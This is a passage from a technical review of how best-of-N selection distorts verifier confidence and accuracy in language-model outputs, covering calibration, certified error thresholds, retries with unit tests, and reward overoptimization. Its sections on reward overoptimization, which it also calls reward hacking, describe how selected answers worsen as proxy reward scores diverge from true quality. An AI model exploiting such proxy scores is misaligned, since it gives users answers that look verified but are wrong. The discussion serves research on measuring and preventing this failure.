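On the remaining fifth of questions, no candidate scores high. Answers with the same high score can be correct 48% or 95% of the time, depending on the other candidates' scores. A system that reports the figures in the last column as its confidence is calibrated for its high-scoring winners. It stays calibrated if its operator acts only when at least three candidates score high, because those answers are correct 93% of the time and their average stated confidence is also 93%.

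Reporting 76% for every high-scoring winner would also be calibrated, as long as the system always samples four candidates and returns a high scorer whenever there is one. But the figure would be wrong with sixteen candidates, or for a user who acts only when three candidates score high. Somani and colleagues' covariance condition gives the requirement for one particular selector, while Proposition 4 gives a stronger requirement that covers every selector using the same information.

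*The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) considers a weather forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast. Dawid proved that such a forecaster expects to be calibrated on any long series of days picked using only information available at the time of each forecast. The result would fail if someone picked the days after seeing the weather, since picking only dry days would make every forecast of rain too high. Best-of-N falls between these cases because the selector doesn't see which answers are correct, but it does use the other answers' scores, which a verifier doesn't have when it scores each answer alone.

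Sometimes no single number is calibrated, because changing the number also changes what the system selects. McMahan and Muralidharan give an example with two ads that have the same raw prediction but true click rates of 70% and 10%. The advertisers bid 4 and 2, respectively, and the system shows any ad whose predicted click rate times its bid is at least 1. If the system predicts 70%, it shows both ads, and users click 40% of the time. If it lowers the prediction to 40%, it shows only the first ad, and users click 70% of the time. If it corrects the prediction after each round, the prediction alternates between 40% and 70% forever.

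A plain best-of-N system avoids this problem, because adjusting all the scores without changing their order doesn't change the winner. The problem can still arise if the system combines the score with something else, such as the cost of a plan, or if it discards answers below a threshold.

### Calibration for each action

Proposition 4's requirement is demanding because, with sixteen candidates, T may include sixteen scores, and no dataset will contain many examples of every combination. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker standard called decision calibration. It considers a specified set of loss functions and of decision rules, which use the predictions to choose actions. The predictions are decision calibrated if, for every loss function and rule in the set, the expected loss computed from the predictions matches the average loss that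 results from following the rule.

Zhao and colleagues show that for decisions among a limited number of actions, this comes down to the average prediction error within the group of cases that lead to each action. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, write the condition for a single decision problem as

E[ 1{action a looks best} × (outcome − forecast) ] = 0, for every action a

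The symbol 1{...} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. In best-of-N, the forecast is the list of N scores, the outcome is the list of which candidates are correct, and the actions are "return candidate 1", "return candidate 2" and so on. The condition requires, for example, that candidate 3's average score equal its accuracy across the questions on which it wins, which rules out a winner's curse in the average score.

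Scores that are calibrated on single answers may not be decision calibrated. Suppose the system in the easy/hard example acts when the winner's score is high and otherwise asks a person. With four candidates, the average score when it acts is 85%, but the accuracy is 76%, so the scores are not decision calibrated for the choice between acting and asking.

Decision calibration concerns the average within each action, so errors can cancel, as they can in the confidence gap. Suppose half of the returned answers score 95%, half score 75%, and 85% of each half are correct. The average score matches the accuracy, but someone who accepts only answers above 90% will find 15% of them wrong when the scores imply 5%. Accepting or rejecting an answer is also an action, so including that choice in the decision problem would expose the error. Zhao and colleagues prove that the top prediction is calibrated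 at every confidence level if and only if the predictions are decision calibrated for everyone who chooses between answering and reporting "I don't know", whatever loss they assign to not answering.

For a forecast over many possible outcomes, full calibration can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. Zhao and colleagues' method achieves the weaker standard, decision calibration, with an amount that grows only polynomially with the numbers of outcomes and actions. Kiyani and colleagues prove that if a person knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated, choosing the action that looks best under the forecast gives the best worst-case result. For best-of-N, that means returning the candidate with the highest score.

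Zhao and colleagues tested the idea on images of skin lesions. A classifier gave probabilities for seven conditions, and a hospital had to decide whether to treat. When the hospital chose the action with the lower predicted loss, the actual loss was generally much greater than predicted. After recalibration, the two almost matched. The original gap looks like an optimizer's curse, but a classifier that was overconfident even before selection could also produce it.

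Their guarantee covers only decision rules based solely on the forecast. It doesn't cover a selector that also uses the length of a solution, a test result or another model's assessment, unless the forecast already accounts for that information.

### When the effect vanishes or reverses

Selection does not harm calibration in the easy/hard example if high-scoring answers are correct 85% of the time on both kinds of question. Hard questions still produce fewer high scores, and sampling more candidates still increases the share of high-scoring selected answers that come from hard questions, but that share no longer affects how often those answers are correct. A verifier could achieve this by fully accounting for difficulty when it scores an answer.

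The rivals' scores can also leave a particular estimate unchanged, or raise it. Senn's compound measures 3 in a class whose other members average 1, and its measurement alone gives an estimate of 2. If half of the variation in true values lies between classes, the rest of the class would be expected to average 1 given a measurement of 3, so the estimate stays at 2 however many other compounds there are. If less of the variation lies between classes, the average of 1 is higher than expected and the estimate rises. If more does, the average is lower than expected and the estimate falls. In the easy/hard example, a high scorer with three high-scoring rivals is correct 95% of the time, well above the verifier's 85%.

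Reversing the first assumption reverses the effect on average. Suppose half of the questions are trick questions, on which 80% of candidates score high but only 45% of those high scorers are correct. On the other half, 20% score high and 95% of those are correct. A single high-scoring candidate is then correct 55% of the time, so a calibrated verifier gives it a score of 55%. A high-scoring winner is correct 64% of the time when chosen from four candidates and 70% when chosen from sixteen. The verifier becomes underconfident because, with more candidates, a larger share of high-scoring winners come from the questions on which a high score is trustworthy. This could happen when a common misconception produces wrong answers that the verifier scores high.

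Selection can also cause underconfidence when the selector has better information than the score. If a system chooses an answer by majority vote but reports a verifier's score, correct answers may win more often than incorrect ones with the same score. The reported score is then too low for the winners, as in Somani and colleagues' example of the 1,000 candidates.

Zhuang and colleagues prove a related result for systems that send a question to longer reasoning when the model's initial confidence is low. Suppose the confidence after reasoning would be calibrated if every question went through it. The model will tend to be overconfident on the questions the system sends if, among questions with the same final confidence, those with lower initial confidence are answered less accurately, and underconfident if they are answered more accurately.

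Somani and colleagues found that scores in Microsoft's advertising system, where a model estimates the probability that an ad is relevant to a search, were much less well calibrated after filtering. Across two regions, the expected calibration error rose from 1.6 to 1.9 points before filtering to 7.8 to 8.1 points afterward, although the model had not changed. The surviving ads' scores were 7.3 and 7.8 points too high on average, and almost all of this overestimate came from differences between surviving and discarded ads with similar scores.

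Somani and colleagues then simulated selection on public advertising data from the company Criteo, where the score was the predicted probability of a click. The selector was a second model that predicted purchases and other conversions using information withheld from the click model. Favouring the ads it ranked highest made the click score about 7 points too low, and favouring those it ranked lowest made it about 8 points too high. On data from the video app Kuaishou, both rules made the score slightly too low. They conclude that no one can predict the direction of the error.

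## What happens to a verifier's confidence when the top-scoring answer is kept

Best-of-N picks an answer by the same score that it then reports, unlike the filters in the advertising tests. Under the assumptions of Proposition 1, this can make a calibrated verifier overconfident but not underconfident. The amount of overconfidence has to be measured.

### Nine verifiers, calibrated on single answers

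Zhuang and colleagues measured the effect with nine verifiers. Three were their own StartLux-Decision models, two were decision models from other developers, and four were general chat models. The verifiers scored answers to variants of GSM8K problems, to problems from five other arithmetic datasets, and to a collection of reasoning tasks. Several language models wrote the answers, so each result is for one answer-writing model paired with one verifier.

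The researchers first calibrated each verifier on single answers by fitting a map from its scores to the observed rate of correct answers. They then used the calibrated verifier for best-of-N selection and measured the confidence gap among the winners. Calibration removes most of the overconfidence that existed before selection, so most of the remaining gap should come from selection.

When the top-scoring answer of 16 candidates was kept, the verifier's stated confidence in it was too high in 111 of 113 pairs. The excess grew with the number of candidates in all 126 runs. Many pairs share problems, a verifier or an answer-writing model, so they amount to far fewer than 113 independent tests. Even so, if selection had no consistent effect, the excess would have shrunk in some runs by chance.

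For five verifiers on unseen datasets, the gap between average stated confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points with between 2 and 32 candidates. A system with an average stated confidence of 90% would be right about 89% of the time with the smallest gap and about 75% of the time with the largest.

Part of the gap may come from the change of dataset, because a calibration fitted on one kind of problem can be wrong for another. Even calibrations that allowed for selection were up to 6.1 points overconfident on unseen datasets. The gap's growth with N is better evidence of a selection effect than its size at any one N, because adding candidates changes neither the problems nor the calibration.

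When the 9-billion-parameter StartLux verifier scored a single answer at 80–90%, the answer was right 92% of the time. When an answer with a score in that range was the top-scoring of 32, it was right 78% of the time. In this range, the verifier was therefore underconfident about single answers and overconfident about top-scoring ones. Someone who tested it only on single answers would have concluded that it was too cautious.

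Zhuang and colleagues were presenting their own models and a correction for this problem, so they had an interest in showing that it is serious. But six of the nine verifiers came from other developers, and because the problem appeared in 111 of 113 cases, those six can account for at most two exceptions.

### Error limits that fail after selection

An operator who accepts only answers above a confidence threshold, and wants at most 5% of them to be wrong, can test possible thresholds on labelled examples.

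Zhuang and colleagues certified thresholds with an exact binomial test at 95% confidence. If a threshold accepts 59 labelled answers and all are correct, they can conclude that the true error rate is below 5%. If one is wrong, they need 93 accepted answers to reach the same conclusion. They tested thresholds in a fixed order and stopped at the first failure, which prevents a threshold from passing just because it got the best chance result among many.

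When thresholds certified on single answers were applied to the best of 16, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairs. The table gives the error rates for the three StartLux verifiers with more candidates. The number in brackets is how many of 20 random splits of the problems exceeded the limit.

| Verifier | Best of 32, unseen datasets | Best of 256, answers from a 0.8-billion-parameter model |
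|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 10.1% (19) | 12.9% (20) |
| 9 billion parameters | 9.3% (20) | 11.6% (20) |
| 27 billion parameters | 7.6% (20) | 7.8% (20) |

The smaller verifiers accepted about twice as many errors as the operator specified, and the largest accepted about 1.5 times as many. The two columns use answers from different models, so N alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

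A threshold can fail in this way even if the average gap is small, because a larger share of the high scores now comes from hard problems, as in the easy/hard example.

### A smaller test with few certificates

The threshold test in *Certified by Abstention* used two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B. Each model wrote up to 64 solutions per GSM8K problem, and the analysis used only problems with at least 32 usable solutions, 149 for Qwen3.5-4B and 243 for Qwen3-4B. In each of 1,000 random splits, the test set a threshold on unselected solutions to half of the problems, then applied it to best-of-N winners from the other half. The target was each model's usual error rate, 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B.

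Two of the five scoring signals produced enough certificates to analyse. One used statistics of the solution's token probabilities, and the other was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The last three columns give the error rate among accepted solutions divided by the target, so values above 1 are violations.

| Model and signal | Splits with a certificate | N = 1 | N = 8 | N = 32 |
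|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 4.5% | 0.87 | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B, token probabilities | 9.3% | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, token probabilities | 3.1% | 0.92 | 1.14 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, probe | 13.6% | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.69 |

With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the error rate among accepted solutions rose from about 9% for single solutions to about 15% for the best of 32, against a target of 10%. With the same kind of probe on Qwen3.5-4B, the error rate was about 11% in both cases.

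The difference probably arose because the probe was much better at choosing solutions from Qwen3.5-4B. The accuracy of the chosen solution rose steadily with N, by 7.7 points according to the main text but 3.8 according to an appendix table. Since fewer of the chosen solutions were wrong, fewer wrong solutions could pass the threshold.

Most splits produced no certificate because the calibration sets were small. The test allows a 10% chance of failure and divides that allowance among up to 20 thresholds. Certifying a 10% error rate therefore requires at least 51 accepted solutions if all are correct, and more if any are wrong. Each split of the Qwen3-4B problems left 122 for calibration, and the solutions to about 13 of them were wrong. The probe rarely ranked enough correct solutions above the wrong ones, so the procedure usually accepted nothing.

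The figure of 1.52 is imprecise because it rests on about 45 splits, all drawn from the same 243 problems. Those splits are also a selected group, since a split is more likely to produce a certificate if its calibration half happens to contain few high-scoring errors. But lucky calibration halves can't explain the rise with N, because each split keeps the same threshold at every N, and the error rates were below target for single solutions.

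The overall failure rate would have hidden the problem, because splits where the procedure accepts nothing count as error-free. Across all 1,000 splits, the error rate exceeded the target in at most 5.6% for any signal, well within the 10% allowance. A certificate issued in 4.5% of splits could be wrong every time and still satisfy the guarantee. In one simulation with known error rates, the procedure issued certificates in 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong.

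### When the chosen answer gets worse

On Qwen3-4B, the solutions the probe chose were most accurate when it picked from two candidates and about three points less accurate when it picked from 32. This drop in accuracy is a different failure from inflated confidence, and researchers call it *reward overoptimization* or *reward hacking*.

Suppose a verifier's confidence in a single sampled answer averages 60%, and 60% of those answers are right. When it scores 16 candidates and only the top-scoring one is kept, its average confidence in the kept answer rises to 80%. If accuracy rises to 72%, the confidence is 8 points too high, but sampling more candidates still helped. If accuracy falls to 55%, the confidence is 25 points too high, and the user would have been better off with a single answer.

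Recalibration could correct the stated confidence in both cases, but the verifier would still pick the same answers, so accuracy in the second case can improve only with fewer candidates or a different way of choosing among them. Stopping at the N with the highest accuracy doesn't ensure that the winning score is calibrated.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Getting people to judge the very large number of answers such experiments need would be expensive, so researchers use a fixed "gold" reward model instead. They train a "proxy" model on comparisons labelled by the gold model, select answers by the proxy's score, and track the gold model's scores for those answers.

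Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used this method for best-of-N in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They trained small proxy models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell as N grew, while the proxy score kept rising. They linked the fall in the gold score to the winner's curse.

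A more artificial test used 60,000 answers to one prompt and a proxy score that agreed with the true score except near the top, where higher proxy scores meant lower true scores. Reversing just the top 5% was enough to make the winner's true score eventually fall as more answers were sampled.

### Why accuracy can fall as N grows

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that explains why a small defect near the top matters so much. Let u be an answer's rank among all the answers a model might give to a question, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the accuracy of answers at that rank. The accuracy of best-of-N is then

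V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The factor N u^(N−1) is the probability density of the winner's score percentile, u, when there are N candidates. The winner is in the top 1% of scores about 8% of the time with 8 candidates, 47% with 64, and 92% with 256. A verifier that ranks answers well overall can therefore still do badly with many candidates if it ranks the highest-scoring answers poorly. Accuracy can fall as N grows only if Q falls somewhere, meaning that some higher-ranked answers are correct less often than lower-ranked ones.

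As the number of candidates N grows, the true quality of the top-scoring answer can change direction more than once. Khalaf and colleagues go too far in stating that it changes direction at most once, whatever the true quality of answers at each rank. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-N accuracy can't change direction more often than Q, the true quality at each score rank, does. Suppose that 40% of answers in the bottom half of scores are correct, 80% of those between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 20% of those between the 90th and 99th, and all of those in the top 1%. Accuracy is then 55% for a single answer, 61% for the best of three, 42% for the best of 20 and 71% for the best of 100. An operator who stopped testing at 20 candidates would wrongly conclude that more sampling only lowers accuracy.

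Noise alone can cause a dip in Q if very large errors are common enough, though it doesn't under the normal model discussed earlier. Gui and colleagues show that if the noise has heavy tails, so that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, the very highest scores carry almost no information about quality. Accuracy then falls back towards that of a random pick. If poor answers have noisier scores than good ones, accuracy can fall below that of a random pick, even when the noise is normal.

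Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that both groups have normally distributed scores. Correct answers have the higher mean, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. With two candidates, the difference in means matters most and selection helps. With very many, the larger spread of the wrong answers wins. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

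N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

Here μ_c and μ_w are the mean scores of correct and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, and σ_c is 1 and σ_w is 1.4, then N* is about 23. Reducing σ_w to 1.25 raises N* to about 3,000. So a small difference in spread determines whether the decline appears at a practical number of candidates. An operator would need a good estimate of that difference to predict the turning point.

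Wrong answers might have more variable scores partly because there are more ways to be wrong. With many samples, a model also produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this as a second phase of best-of-N, in which the reward model relies on features that correlated with quality in training but don't in these unfamiliar answers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with a formal bound: as N increases, best-of-N is more likely to pick answers on which the learned and true rewards disagree.

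### How often accuracy falls in practice

Yano and colleagues tested six recent reward models on a collection of 10,000 answers per problem. The collection covers 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model answering it, in school and competition maths, formal proofs and programming. The chance that at least one candidate was correct rose quickly with the number of candidates, N, but the accuracy of the chosen answer often rose more slowly, levelled off or fell. Correct answers had the higher mean score in about 89% of cases, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, and this combination can make accuracy fall as N grows.

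Gui and colleagues found that declines were much rarer. They tested 13 reward models on public data with 32 answers per question. The five tasks were two sets of maths and science questions, a general knowledge test, an instruction-following test, and a programming test called MBPP+. In six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, answers in the top eighth of scores were less accurate than average, and all six involved the programming test.

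Adding candidates clearly reduced accuracy with four of these six. With Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was 5.9 points lower at 32. With Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, even a second candidate reduced accuracy, and the losses by 32 candidates were 16.5, 17.1 and 7.6 points. Nemotron's accuracy fell despite its 340 billion parameters. The decline in Kang and colleagues' tests also occurred on questions about code.

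Gui and colleagues examined higher scores on maths problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no statistically clear decline appeared on either dataset, even with 256 candidates.

When the researchers gave a reward model called Tulu only the answers to MATH-500 questions, accuracy peaked at four candidates and was 6.0 points lower at 256. There was no clear decline when they kept the usual chat format and put a placeholder where the question should be. The change of format, rather than the missing question, may therefore have caused the decline.

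The two studies disagree less than they seem to. If the bad answers are all in the top 0.1% of scores, the best of 32 comes from that group only about 3% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of 1,000. A failure that appears in a pool of 10,000 answers may therefore not show up in pools of 32 or 256. Gui and colleagues also required clear statistical evidence that average accuracy fell across a whole task, and that average can stay level while accuracy on some problems falls.

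Gui and colleagues found no decline in accuracy on maths, but they did not measure stated confidence. Zhuang and colleagues found overconfidence after selection on similar material (GSM8K variants and other arithmetic problems). The two studies used different verifiers and answer-writing models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but together they fit Proposition 1, which doesn't require overall accuracy to fall.

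### Limiting the number of candidates

Where accuracy does fall, an operator can sample fewer candidates. Gui and colleagues used half of each task's questions to detect a problem and choose a maximum number of candidates, then tested that limit on the other half. In the six combinations with a problem, accuracy was 9.2 points higher with the limit than with 32 candidates. Averaged over all 65 combinations, the gain was less than one point, because most needed no limit.

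A standard test of a reward model measures how often it ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. This test was almost as good at predicting where a limit would help as a measure that uses only the top scores. In this data, an operator who ran the standard test would usually have had some warning. The test doesn't guarantee a warning elsewhere. In one simulation, best-of-N failed even though the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

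Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labelled answers. After at least 32 samples, it fits two normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. Sampling stops if the other distribution has the larger spread and N has passed the estimated N*. For the reward model with the most frequent declines in accuracy, the rule improved accuracy on the datasets where those declines occurred and saved computation. It gave no gain where accuracy was still rising, and it would stop too early if the wrong answers had the higher mean score.

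Limiting N, the number of sampled answers, reduces inflated confidence only as far as it reduces selection. A limit of one, which was the best choice for three of the reward models on the programming test, removes selection. With a limit of 16, the winning score can still be too high, as it was for nearly all the pairs that Zhuang and colleagues tested with 16 answers.

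## How much a passed test is worth after many attempts

A unit test or a proof checker returns only pass or fail, so selection has no winning score to inflate. A developer can still estimate how confident a user should be in a program that passed its tests by counting how often passing programs turn out to be correct. That estimate can be too high if the system made many attempts before one passed.

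### The value of a single pass

The value of a pass depends on three quantities. Let p be the chance that a sampled answer to a question is correct. Let t be the *true-accept rate*, the fraction of correct answers that pass, and f the *false-accept rate*, the fraction of wrong answers that pass. A sample is correct and passes with probability pt, and it is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Therefore

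P(correct, given a pass) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

If a correct answer passes the test with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, a pass multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by t/f. Suppose every correct answer passes and so does one wrong answer in ten, so that t/f is 10. For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, a pass raises the odds from 1:1 to 10:1, or a 91% chance. For an answer with a 5% chance, it raises them from 1:19 to 10:19, or a 34% chance.

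The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula. If attempts at one question are independent, an answer that first passes on the tenth attempt is as likely to be correct as one that passes on the first. Iyengar proves that the same holds for a system that collects N answers and picks at random among those that pass. With s = pt + (1 − p)f as the chance that a sample passes, the probability that the system returns a correct answer is

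(pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More attempts push the second factor towards 1, while the first factor stays fixed and sets a ceiling on accuracy.

### Retries let hard questions through

Across many questions, the value of a pass does change with the number of attempts. Suppose p is 0.5 for half of the questions and 0.05 for the other half, and the test is the same as before. The system keeps sampling answers until one passes or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

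| Attempts allowed | Easy questions with a pass | Hard questions with a pass | Accuracy of passing answers | Questions given a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 14.5% | 79% | 7% |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 79% | 66% | 30% |
| no limit | 100% | 100% | 63% | 37% |

A developer who found that 79% of passing answers were correct on single attempts, and gave every passing answer that confidence, would be 13 points overconfident when the model gets up to ten attempts. Selection causes the whole gap, through the same shift towards hard questions that affects high verifier scores. Retries still raise the share of all questions that get a correct answer from 27.5% to 59%.

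The system could avoid the overconfidence by taking into account how many attempts failed, a number it already has. In this example, an answer that passes on the first attempt is right 79% of the time, compared with 47% for one that passes on the fifth and 35% for one that passes on the tenth.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this decline in mathematical solutions written by Qwen3-8B. The verifier compared only the final answer with a reference. Three mathematicians judged 100 passing solutions from each of three groups of questions, without knowing which group a solution came from. They rejected 28% of the solutions to questions where the first pass came on the first or second attempt, 35% where it came on the third or fourth, and 49% where it came on the fifth to eighth. With 100 solutions per group, the rise from 28% to 35% could be chance, but the rise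 to 49% is hard to explain that way.

These percentages include solutions that reached the right answer by unsound reasoning, so they overstate how often the final answer was wrong. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, that such solutions remain common regardless of how the extra samples are drawn or searched.

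Rao and colleagues also argue that, as the number of attempts grows, nearly all first passes will be false. This is true only if the model has practically no chance of success on some questions. In the example above, the model always has at least a 5% chance, so the error rate among late passes levels off at about 66%.

### When to stop trying

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) is an influential early study of this problem. The researchers used the standard tests for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, as the verifier, and much larger test suites to decide which programs were really correct. Programs that passed the standard tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. If a weak model's passing answers are right less often than a strong model's first attempts, the weak model can't match the strong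 model's accuracy however many times it tries. This was true of several of the models they compared with GPT-4o.

They also asked how many attempts to allow when mistakes are penalized. Each correct program earned 1 point, each wrong program that passed lost points, and computation didn't affect the score. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, and it was often below ten in other settings. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

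These low limits depend on the penalty. If a wrong answer is penalized no more than no answer, the formula implies that extra attempts never hurt. With a penalty of c, another attempt is worthwhile only if an answer that passes on that attempt has a probability above c/(1 + c) of being correct. In the worked example, the best limit is four attempts when c is 1, two when c is 2, and none when c is 4, because an answer that passes on the first attempt is correct 79% of the time, below the 80% threshold.

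Stroebl and colleagues explain the decline with a model that divides tasks into easy and hard. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they estimated that 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% success rate, and the rest were hard, with a 13% success rate. They put the false-accept rate at 25%. By the formula, passing programs would be right 84% of the time after one attempt and 72% with no limit on attempts. Their measurements varied more than this model suggests. The error rate among passing programs rose sharply with attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and they could not explain the difference.

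### Stronger models and the same tests

Researchers use "false positive rate" for two quantities, which can move in opposite directions. Stroebl and colleagues measured the fraction of passing programs that are wrong, which is lower for stronger models. Iyengar measured f, the fraction of wrong programs that pass, and found that it is higher for stronger models, ranging on HumanEval from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This finding is separate from Stroebl and colleagues' result, although Iyengar describes it as a replication.

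Both can be true because stronger models give far fewer wrong answers. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass. If all correct programs pass, 88% of the weak model's passing programs are right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. But a developer who applied the weak model's f to the strong model would expect more than 99% of the strong model's passing programs to be right.

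A developer can adjust a verifier that gives scores for a new model by resetting the threshold for accepting an answer. Iyengar found that, at a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted a larger share of wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B than from Llama-3.1-8B. The difference disappeared after he reset the thresholds to accept 90% of each Llama model's correct answers. A test suite has no such threshold, so the developer has to measure its error rates again or write better tests.

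### Experiments with unreliable verifiers

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) measures how accuracy falls as a verifier makes more errors. A 1-billion-parameter model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 GSM8K problems, and an exact grader marked them. Hou then reversed some of the verdicts at random and used the altered verdicts to select an answer to each problem. Accuracy was 77% with no verdicts reversed, 53% with 10% reversed, 29% with 30% reversed and 21% with half reversed, which is no better than taking a single answer.

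The 53% result shows the effect of retries. About 21% of the model's answers were correct, so with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the formula gives a single answer a 70% chance of being correct if it passes. With 32 answers per question, almost every question had at least one pass, including the 23% of questions for which none of the answers was correct. Someone who relied on the 70% figure would have been about 17 points overconfident.

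The same unreliable verdicts did much less harm in training than in selection. When Hou trained the model on verdicts with 10% reversed, two runs improved 91% and 106% as much as with exact verdicts, while selection improved only 57% as much. Training averages over many verdicts, so random errors tend to cancel, whereas one bad verdict can make a selector return a wrong answer.

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions. The simplest method tries each unsolved question in turn. A better one favours questions that a related model has solved before. With an error-free verifier and an average of 16 attempts per question, a small model, Pythia-1.4B, solved 11.1 percentage points more of the MATH problems with the better method than with the simplest one. The gain fell to 6.7 points when 2% of wrong answers passed the verifier, and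 to 0.6 points when 5% did.

False accepts have this effect because a question leaves the queue once any answer passes. If the model can never solve a question and 5% of wrong answers pass, the question has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer within 16 attempts. Both methods therefore accept wrong answers to many of the questions the model can't solve. False rejections were much less harmful. Rejecting 20% of correct answers either barely changed the gain or increased it, since the system could try those questions again.

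A low false-accept rate doesn't by itself make a pass informative. Bae turned several reward models into pass/fail verifiers by setting score thresholds, and tested them on questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually got wrong, with an average of two attempts per question. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one threshold for the reward model ArmorRM accepted only 5% of wrong answers, but also only about 5% of correct ones. The system accepted correct answers to 1.0% of the questions and wrong answers to 7.8%, so about 11% of accepted answers were correct. That is about the same as the model's accuracy without a verifier, as the formula predicts when t/f is close to 1.

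On hard MATH-500 problems, the share of accepted answers that were correct depended heavily on the verifier. With thresholds that again accepted 5% of wrong answers, the share was about 64% for a Qwen process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution, and about 20% for the reward model InternLM2.

Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, estimates the success and error rates from a small set of labelled questions, then chooses how many answers to sample and how much to check them. Across the settings tested, some version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. This is good evidence for measuring a verifier before choosing N, although even an accurate plan may leave a user overconfident in the answers that pass.

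### What a second check can repair

A second test helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the t/f ratios of several verifiers multiply if an answer must pass all of them and their errors are independent given whether the answer is correct. In the worked example, adding a second independent test with the same error rates would multiply the odds by 100 instead of 10. With up to ten attempts, 94% of passing answers would then be correct, instead of 66%. If the second test accepted exactly the same wrong answers as the first, the figure would stay at 66%.

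Rerunning a deterministic test always gives the same verdict. Repeated calls to a language-model judge can give different verdicts, and a majority vote among them removes some random errors but can also make a shared mistake more certain. In an example from Iyengar, 60% of wrong answers have a 75% chance of passing each call, and the other 40% have a 5% chance. One call accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%, because it accepts every answer that most calls accept. If 40% of answers are correct, and the judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers on every call and rejects the rest, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 56% with one call to 50% with the majority vote.

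A majority vote over judge calls lowers the value of a pass if it increases the acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones. Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges, choosing one at random for each call and taking the majority of up to nine calls. On MATH-500, nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the accuracy of the returned answer hardly changed. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised that of correct answers by 7%, and accuracy with 64 candidates rose by 4.8 points.

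For software, developers can write new tests to catch mistakes the old ones miss. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a two-stage way to do this for SWE-Bench Verified. The first stage adds tests for relevant code that the original tests never run. The second creates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then adds tests that reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the earlier tests, or about 20%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an automated auditor looked for inputs on which a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix, and rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every test.

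Some of those rejected patches may have been correct, because a valid fix can differ from the reference in ways that the task allows. Before its main evaluation, SWE-ABS found that its new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on details of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. Stricter tests make a pass more informative only if they reduce false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. They also don't remove the effect of retries unless f reaches zero, as it does for a sound proof checker when the formal statement matches the problem. A pass then means that the answer is correct, regardless of the number of attempts.

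## Majority voting: inflated vote shares and agreement on wrong answers

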